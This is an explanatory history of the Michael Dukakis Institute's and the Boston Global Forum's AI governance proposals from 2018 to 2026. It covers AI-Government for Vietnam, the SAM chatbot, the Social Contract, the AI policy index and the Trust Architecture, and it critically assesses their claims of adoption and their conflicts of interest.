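*The concept of AI-government*, by Dukakis, Nguyen, Choucri and Patterson (2018), described how a state could use AI in its own work. It is dated 25 June, two months after the conference. In a press release, the Michael Dukakis Institute (2018) called the application of AI to government Nguyen's "brainchild".

The paper defines e-government as the use of information and communication technology to improve the performance of public agencies. AI-Government would go further and apply AI to decisions in all critical public functions, including the evaluation of officials. With e-government, a family can apply for public housing on a website, but a clerk still decides who gets an apartment. With AI-Government, a system would assess the applications and recommend a tenant, or perhaps choose one.

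A National Decision Making and Data Center in the office of the president or prime minister would be the core of the system. It would collect data from every ministry, province, city, village and school, and use them to guide services and evaluate programs and officials. The full text, in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Investment in AI in India can help move the whole field ahead*, lists nine areas of public service, from health care to fishing, and proposes AI hospitals and AI schools for remote and mountainous areas.

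The paper places AI-Government in two of the seven layers but does not identify them. One must be layer 6. The other is probably layer 4, because the tasks include regulations for automated services and for data collection, though layer 7 is also possible.

In the paper's design, the data center guides and informs human decisions without replacing them, a point Dukakis repeated in the press release. But the paper also proposes automated public services, including a system for "targeting, allocation, and monitoring" in public housing. If software allocates apartments automatically, it determines who gets one unless an official reviews the case. The paper does not require a review or give applicants a right of appeal.

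The data center would make suggestions to officials and also supply the data for judging their performance, which could make its advice hard to refuse. Officials could excuse a mistake by saying they had followed the system's suggestion, but not if they had overruled it. The proposal describes data as an "objective basis" for such evaluations, but somebody in the prime minister's office would still have to choose what to measure. For example, a headteacher may look excellent by exam results and poor by the number of students who drop out.

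One of the tasks in the paper is to regulate the collection of data from the "Party Office, National Assembly", which is a strange item in a general plan for democracies. It is there because the institute developed the principles of AI-Government for Vietnam, as *Vietnam's breakthrough strategy for AI economy* (Furman, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) stated that July. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Vietnam's planning minister had brought a delegation to the institute on 23 April, two days before the conference on the seven-layer model.

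The Vietnamese strategy is bolder than the June paper. Furman and colleagues called the data center the "brain" that would support AI decision-making and the country's administration. They wanted every citizen to have a blockchain ID, a digital identity stored in a shared, tamper-resistant record, whereas the June paper had mentioned such IDs only for corporations and other organizations. The first advantage they listed for Vietnam was its single-party, centralized political system.

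This is difficult to reconcile with a model for next-generation democracy. Before the conference, the Michael Dukakis Institute had written that AI could help protect democracies from authoritarianism. A center that gathers data from every village could help a one-party state bring doctors to the mountains, but it could also help the state watch the people who live there. The June paper provides for feedback from civil society but sets no limits on what the center may collect, even though respect for privacy is one of the tests in layer 2. Furman and colleagues also listed slow decisions and too little personal accountability among Vietnam's weaknesses, but they did not discuss whether its government met the condition that users of AI be ethical themselves.

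### SAM and GROW360

Dukakis and colleagues gave two examples of AI projects already in use for policymaking. The better known was SAM (Semantic Analysis Machine), which they called "the world’s first AI politician, created and operating in New Zealand". The entrepreneur Nick Gerritsen and the company Touchtech developed it with Langelaar and other researchers at Victoria University of Wellington.

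SAM was far less capable than this description suggests. *Meet SAM, the artificially intelligent politician* (Corner, 2017) reported that SAM was a pilot when it launched in November 2017. Gerritsen said that it existed "in a very basic form", and the group first wanted to find out whether people would talk to a virtual politician at all. CNN (2017) found that SAM could explain how to vote and discuss set topics. When someone asked about Donald Trump or North Korea's nuclear program, SAM replied that any input was helpful even if it had no specific response yet.

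According to Victoria University of Wellington's *Meet the world's first virtual politician* (2017), SAM was receiving more than 2,000 messages a day by December, and visitors to its website could fill in a survey. Langelaar hoped that a later version could develop policy and help implement it.

The most ambitious account is the New Zealand Government's *Sam*, a page from a technology showcase in February 2018. It says that SAM collects opinions from news sites and social media, detects the emotions in them and links them to policies. SAM also profiles how agreeable and open each user is, which affects how much that user's opinion counts. This weighting conflicts with SAM's promise, on the same page, to treat every New Zealander equally. The page also says that SAM was still learning and could answer only a limited range of questions.

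SAM was therefore "operating" in the sense that people could chat with it, but there is no record of a lawmaker using its findings. Scoop's *Democracy's New Best Friend*, a 2024 press release for a successor called Parker, mentions more than 85 news articles about SAM but no policy that SAM influenced.

The other example, GROW360, fits even less well because it is a Japanese tool for hiring and assessing staff, not for making policy. The slide presentation *AI×ビッグデータ活用ツール GROW* (Fukuhara, 2018), by its founder, explains that it combines ratings from colleagues with a personality test and uses AI to correct the results for lies and bias. A government could perhaps adapt such a tool to evaluate its officials, as the AI-Government paper proposes. Both examples also came from people with ties to AIWS. Langelaar had a slot at the April conference, and the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Standards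 for an AI Citizen* lists Masahiro Fukuhara, GROW360's founder, as a member of the standards committee. In October, SAM and GROW360 were presented again as current projects for policymaking.

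## How the work was organized and what became of its plans

### The Standards and Practice Committee

Most of the unfinished work on the seven-layer model fell to the AIWS Standards and Practice Committee, which Dukakis announced at the April 2018 conference. Besides writing the standards for layer 3, it had seven tasks, according to the Boston Global Forum:

- Collect information on threats and possible harm from AI.
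- Connect companies, universities and governments so that they can prevent this harm.
- Take part in audits of behavior and decisions in the creation of AI.
- Produce an index and a report on AI threats and identify their sources.
- Report on how far governments, companies, universities and individuals respect ethics codes and standards.
- Work with the UN to call for an AI Peace Treaty.
- Work with AI experts on a joint announcement that they will not work on AI weapons.

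This was a lot to ask of committee members, most of whom had demanding jobs elsewhere. An early notice from the Michael Dukakis Institute listed 18 members. The committee reached 21 when Jason Furman and Marc Rotenberg joined, according to the institute's *Announcing AIWS Standards and Practice Committee newest members*. Two more professors, from St. Petersburg and the US Naval War College, brought it to 23, and the Forum's fullest list has 24 names.

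About half of the 24 were academics. They included Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Patrick Winston, both of MIT, and Hiroshi Ishiguro, who builds humanoid robots in Osaka. Ian Goodfellow came from Google and Kazuo Yano from Hitachi. Other members included Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official, and two former heads of state or government, Vaira Vike-Freiberga of Latvia and Beatriz Merino of Peru. The committee did not lack expertise, since many of these people knew a great deal about AI or regulation.

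The members were rather poorly suited to the weapons task. Thomas Creely, the newcomer from the Naval War College, directed the college's program on ethics and emerging military technology and served on a NATO technical team, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The AIWS Standards and Practice Committee gladly announced the newest members*. Derek Reveron taught at the same college. The planned announcement would have had experts refuse any project that develops AI weapons, which two professors at a Navy college could hardly have supported. It made no distinction between acceptable and unacceptable projects, although people who study military ethics may know best how to make one. The notices about new members list only the first five tasks, followed by an ellipsis, so the institute may have dropped the two tasks about weapons or just shortened the list.

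The committee's clearest product is *AIWS-G7 Summit Initiative 2019* (Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019), which addressed the G7 for a second year. The paper does not carry the committee's name, but all ten authors, this time including Vike-Freiberga, were members. It uses "AI World Society" to mean "the future shape of governance", in which AI helps governments make decisions and gives citizens a larger voice. A year earlier, the name had meant a set of values and protocols for AI itself. The paper is not a standard or a report on threats. It also announced two discussions with the Club de Madrid on AI and democracy, the first in Vietnam in July 2019 and the second in Madrid that October.

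### Who did the work

The professors mostly wrote papers and spoke at events. The former presidents and prime ministers signed documents, chaired meetings and provided contacts. Nguyen seems to have done most of the rest. In a 2020 foreword, Dukakis thanked him for developing the institute's proposals on AI policy, organizing the Forum's meetings, establishing AIWS and preparing its Social Contract. Dukakis was a friend and his tribute was generous, but it is consistent with the institute's small size. Allan Cytryn, who headed its New York office, also worked for a consulting firm that advises clients on disaster recovery and cyberattacks, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Allan Cytryn*.

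Speaking at other people's conferences was an inexpensive way for the institute to reach officials. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS Standards and Practice Committee Members to Speak at AI World Government* announced that Dukakis, Patterson, Choucri and Rotenberg would appear at a three-day forum for public agencies in Washington in June 2019. One session was on the "Model of AI Government". The institute offered its readers $200 off the registration fee. Eliot Weinman, founder of the similarly named AI World conference, sat on the committee. AIWS was one of the "hundreds of efforts" to standardize ethical AI that, according to the notice, were under way around the world in isolation from one another.

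The World Leader in AIWS Award has been the steadiest part of the program. After Gurria in 2018, the Boston Global Forum's *World Leaders in AIWS Award* lists one recipient a year:

| Year | Recipient | Described as |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Vint Cerf | Internet pioneer |
| 2020 | Judea Pearl | UCLA professor |
| 2021 | Stavros Lambrinidis | EU ambassador to the United States |
| 2022 | Amandeep Singh Gill | UN envoy on technology |
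| 2023 | Sanae Takaichi | Japanese economic security minister |
| 2024 | Alondra Nelson | Acting director of the White House science office |
| 2025 | Audrey Tang | No office listed |

The award also helped recruit people. Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, agreed to mentor a new AIWS program when he accepted the award, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *UCLA Professor Judea Pearl Is Named 2020 World Leader*. Cerf signed the Social Contract the year after his award. Such recipients lend an initiative credibility, but accepting a prize does not commit them to the initiative's rules.

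*Shaping Futures*, the institute's online magazine, mostly comments on AI news from the AIWS point of view, and some of the comments are useful. In autumn 2026 a researcher reported that an AI agent had chosen a gene therapy for epileptic mice and guided the injection. In response, the Forum proposed three conditions for laboratories that let AI act on living things: a named person must authorize every irreversible step, no software may be able to override the emergency stop, and the laboratory must publish a complete record. The institute published this proposal on its own site, in *AIWS*. A laboratory could adopt all three conditions immediately, which is not true of most of the 2018 charter.

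### From the seven layers to a social contract

By March 2020 the founders had added the AIWS Innovation Network. AIWS would publish principles, and the network would develop apps and other solutions consistent with them. The network promised to monitor how governments and companies use AI, and to publish fact-based reports naming those who break AIWS norms. The network's seven founders included Alex Pentland, a data scientist at MIT, and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University. The Boston Global Forum's *Artificial Intelligence World Society* lists the Massachusetts government and MIT among the network's sponsors but does not specify what either contributed.

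A "social contract" had replaced the seven layers as the norms in question. *Framework For Social Contract 2020* (Choucri, Dukakis and colleagues, 2020) set out a first version on 5 May. The final text followed on 9 September, and *Social Contract for the AI Age* (Dukakis, Vīķe-Freiberga and colleagues, 2020) presented it as the basis for a new kind of society. The contract covers how each nation behaves, how nations deal with companies and other non-state actors, and how they connect with one another. Part of the argument for it was that the pandemic had shown a need for new ways to share data and coordinate action.

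Dukakis compared the Social Contract to the internet's TCP/IP protocols. TCP/IP spread because a computer cannot join the internet without it, but a government loses nothing by ignoring the contract. The contract also had no parties in the usual sense. Ten people signed it, and MIT's catalogue record lists the same ten as its authors. The list of signatories puts "Latvia" beside Vike-Freiberga's name, but she had left office in 2007 and could not bind the country.

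The partnership with the Club de Madrid did bring in people who were then in power. A week after the contract appeared, the club's new president, Danilo Türk, and Spain's secretary of state Manuel Muñiz opened a series of moderated discussions with Dukakis on a social contract for AI, according to the *Final Report Policy Lab Transatlantic Approaches on de Digital Age* (2020). That December, Dukakis wrote that the partners would ask national governments to commit to the contract. A year later the Forum launched a Global Alliance for Digital Governance, with speakers including Shinzo Abe and a member of the European Parliament. John Cabot University's *JCU Institute of Future and Innovation Studies Joins High-Level Global AI Initiative* names one new partner, the university's own institute, but no government.

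### The plans and the record

The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Plan 2020 and the Future of the AIWS 7-Layer Model* gave 20 February 2020 as the deadline for the seven layers; the applications were to follow. The table compares the main promises with the closest documented results.

| Promise of 2018 | Nearest documented result |
|---|---|
| All seven layers by 20 February 2020 | Still an aim after the deadline |
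| AIWS International Court and AIWS University | None |
| Index and report on AI threats | None; the Forum planned similar work in 2026 |
| Report on respect for ethics codes | A ranking of 30 countries' AI policies (2020) |
| Call for an AI Peace Treaty with the UN | Proposals for broader agreements on AI |
| Joint refusal by experts to work on AI weapons | None |

It is fairly certain that the deadline was missed. The Forum's description of AIWS must date from after February, because it places Rotenberg at the institute, which he joined in the summer of 2020. That description still lists "establish concepts and principles for the 7-layer AIWS" as part of the mission. The evidence on the court, the university, the threat index and the weapons announcement is only indirect. The Boston Global Forum's biography of Nguyen and the long profile by Nakayama cover his awards, books and frameworks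 in detail but mention none of these four. Both might have left out a small report, but they would have mentioned a working court.

The proposed treaty made slightly more progress. In 2020, Dukakis suggested that the UN could pursue a global agreement to limit AI to constructive uses. Rotenberg writes in *CAIDP 2020 The Year in Review* that Choucri, speaking for the institute that December, proposed an International Accord on AI for 2021. Neither proposal was a draft treaty that defined a weapon or set up a system of inspection.

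*Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), a ranking of countries, is the most substantial work the institute has published on AI. Rotenberg ran the project through the Center for AI and Digital Policy, then part of the institute. The ranking covers the 25 largest economies and five other countries, including Estonia and Rwanda. Twenty-three volunteers drafted the country reports and discussed them in weekly meetings, and outside experts reviewed the work. Rotenberg's team separated what a government had endorsed from what it had carried out, and admitted that implementation was much harder to measure. The report's recommendations included a halt to facial recognition for mass surveillance.

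The Boston Global Forum's *The AI Social Contract Index, A New Report That Ranks AI Policies* (2020) calls the index a "year-long assessment", but Rotenberg wrote that it came together "in a few months". The Michael Dukakis Institute's *HAI 2020 Nomination* quotes the Dutch legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who called it "a trove of materials".

The index took its name from the Social Contract, but Rotenberg's team started from the OECD/G20 principles on AI and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The team's first finding was that, of the hundreds of ethical frameworks for AI, only the OECD/G20 principles, which more than 50 governments had endorsed, had significantly shaped what national governments do. This was awkward for AIWS, because the institute's own center had found, two and a half years after the seven-layer model came out, that such models had made little difference to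 governments.

### The turn to trust

In 2025 the Forum moved further into finance. It introduced an AI-Finance Platform, an "AIWS Bank" and a Boston Finance Accord, which it described as round-the-clock ethical oversight of AI in finance. A related accord was "adopted" at the Forum's own Shinzo Abe Conference in Tokyo.

The next large framework, the Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Trust Architecture for the AI Age* (2026), came out on 15 March 2026. It has three layers instead of seven. Trust Standards set out what an AI system must do, Trust Infrastructure puts the standards into practice, and a Trusted Order extends them to cooperation between countries. Assessors would score each AI system from 0 to 100. Institutions and countries would also get scores, and a country with a high enough score could receive a "Trust Passport" that other members recognize.

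This is a much more serious attempt at a standard than the 2018 model. A board of 17 would revise the standards after six weeks of public comment, and its members would have to disclose conflicts of interest and stay out of the decisions affected. The plan for 2026 was to test the score on four real AI systems, in health care, government, technology and finance. The Forum also set its criteria for success in advance. For example, different panel members' scores for the same system should have a correlation of at least 0.80, because a lower correlation would mean that the score depends too much on who does the scoring.

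Some reasons for doubt remain. Nguyen chairs the board, and six of its members, including him and Dukakis, had sat on the 2018 committee. The board also appoints the separate panel that would audit it. The schedule was very tight as well. The Forum wanted signed agreements with all four test organizations by the end of March, but in mid-March it could describe them only by type, such as a hospital network in Japan or South Korea. The report on the tests is due by the end of December 2026.

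Another problem is that the white paper already predicts country scores of 65 to 78 points for Japan and 45 to 60 for Vietnam, two years before the planned assessment. Assessors who know the expected scores may drift toward them. Part of Vietnam's score would depend on how far people can trust public information there, and the paper's main evidence for this is the media system around VietNamNet and the state broadcaster VTV. Nguyen founded VietNamNet, and VTV made him its person of the year, so under the board's rules he should presumably stay out of that assessment.

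The white paper also compares the architecture with the EU's AI Act, a US government framework, an international management standard and UNESCO's recommendation. AIWS does best on nearly all of the twelve points. But the Forum chose the points, and one is a cultural layer that includes its own "AIWS Film Park". Nobody had yet tested the AIWS plan, whereas the AI Act is a law that carries penalties.

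On 27 September 2026 the Forum and AIWS announced the AIWS Trust Observatory, a new form of the 2018 threat index. It would issue warnings at four levels and keep a register of every public safety commitment by AI companies and governments, to compare with what they do. The people and organizations it observes could reply to its findings but not fund its work. The first quarterly report is due at the end of January 2027.

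A register of broken promises would be useful even if it covered only the five or six largest companies. Covering every company and government would be harder for a group that was still inviting volunteers. The rule on funding is sound, but it does not address the conflict of interest created by honoring people whose companies the Forum would monitor. UCLA Samueli's *Judea Pearl Named AI Pioneer by Boston Global Forum* (2026) reported that in July the Forum had named 50 "AI Pioneers", including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Less than three months later, the Forum proposed to watch companies like Altman's. It may be able to do both, but critics will reasonably ask whether it can issue a critical alert about someone it has just honored.

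### The institute in 2026

The Michael Dukakis Institute still exists as a legal entity, and Nguyen is still its director, but it has almost stopped speaking about AI in its own right. In September 2026, the newest item under "Innovation" on its home page was from March 2020, and the newest under "News and Events" was from December 2024. Only *Shaping Futures* was current, and its recent articles were about the Forum and AIWS. The section for the leadership fellows showed the same articles instead of news about fellows.

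Credit for the work has also moved away from the institute. The 2020 index carried the institute's name and copyright, but the Forum published the Trust Architecture and launched the Observatory. The white paper's list of board members gives neither Dukakis nor Nguyen his institute title. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had been the best evidence of the institute's independent work, was receiving grants in its own name by 2023. For most practical purposes, the institute's website is now another outlet for the Forum.

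### Claims of adoption

In his profile of Nguyen, Nakayama wrote that the AIWS trust framework had moved from proposal to "institutional adoption across the democratic world", but none of his evidence shows adoption. He cited a speech by Nguyen at the headquarters of Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, the two white papers that the Forum published that spring, and Nguyen's keynote at the Forum's own conference at Harvard. Inviting Nguyen to speak did not commit the party to his standards, and the Forum's publication of its own white papers does not mean that anyone else adopted them. Nakayama is also a member of the board that would run the standards, so the profile is best read as promotion.

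The outside coverage is not much help, because most of it comes from people connected to the Forum. UCLA reported an honor for its own professor, and John Cabot University reported an alliance that its institute had joined. Weldon wrote for an association of risk managers, who would have a practical interest in the finance proposals, but he relied on Nguyen, Dukakis and Nakayama for nearly all of the article. He named no bank or regulator that had used the proposals.

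Vietnam is the most plausible candidate for real adoption. At an internet forum there, Nguyen encouraged the country to apply AI-Government and presented "Social Value Points", a way to recognize what citizens contribute to society. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Mr. Nguyen Anh Tuan speaks at the Vietnam Internet Forum* states that the points differ substantially from China's social credit system. Concern about the resemblance is understandable, since Dukakis later cited China's scoring of citizens as a practice that experts wanted to ban.

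Nguyen has considerable access to Vietnam's leaders. In October 2025 he moderated a meeting in London with the Communist Party's general secretary, Tô Lâm, and several ministers, where the Forum proposed three programs. One was AIWS Government 24/7, a plan to run public services continuously with the help of AI. The white paper of March 2026 describes it as "underway" in Vietnam but does not name an agency that runs it. In May 2026, at a roundtable at Harvard Business School, Nguyen was still proposing areas of collaboration to VNPT, the Vietnamese telecommunications company, according to the Boston Global Forum (2026).
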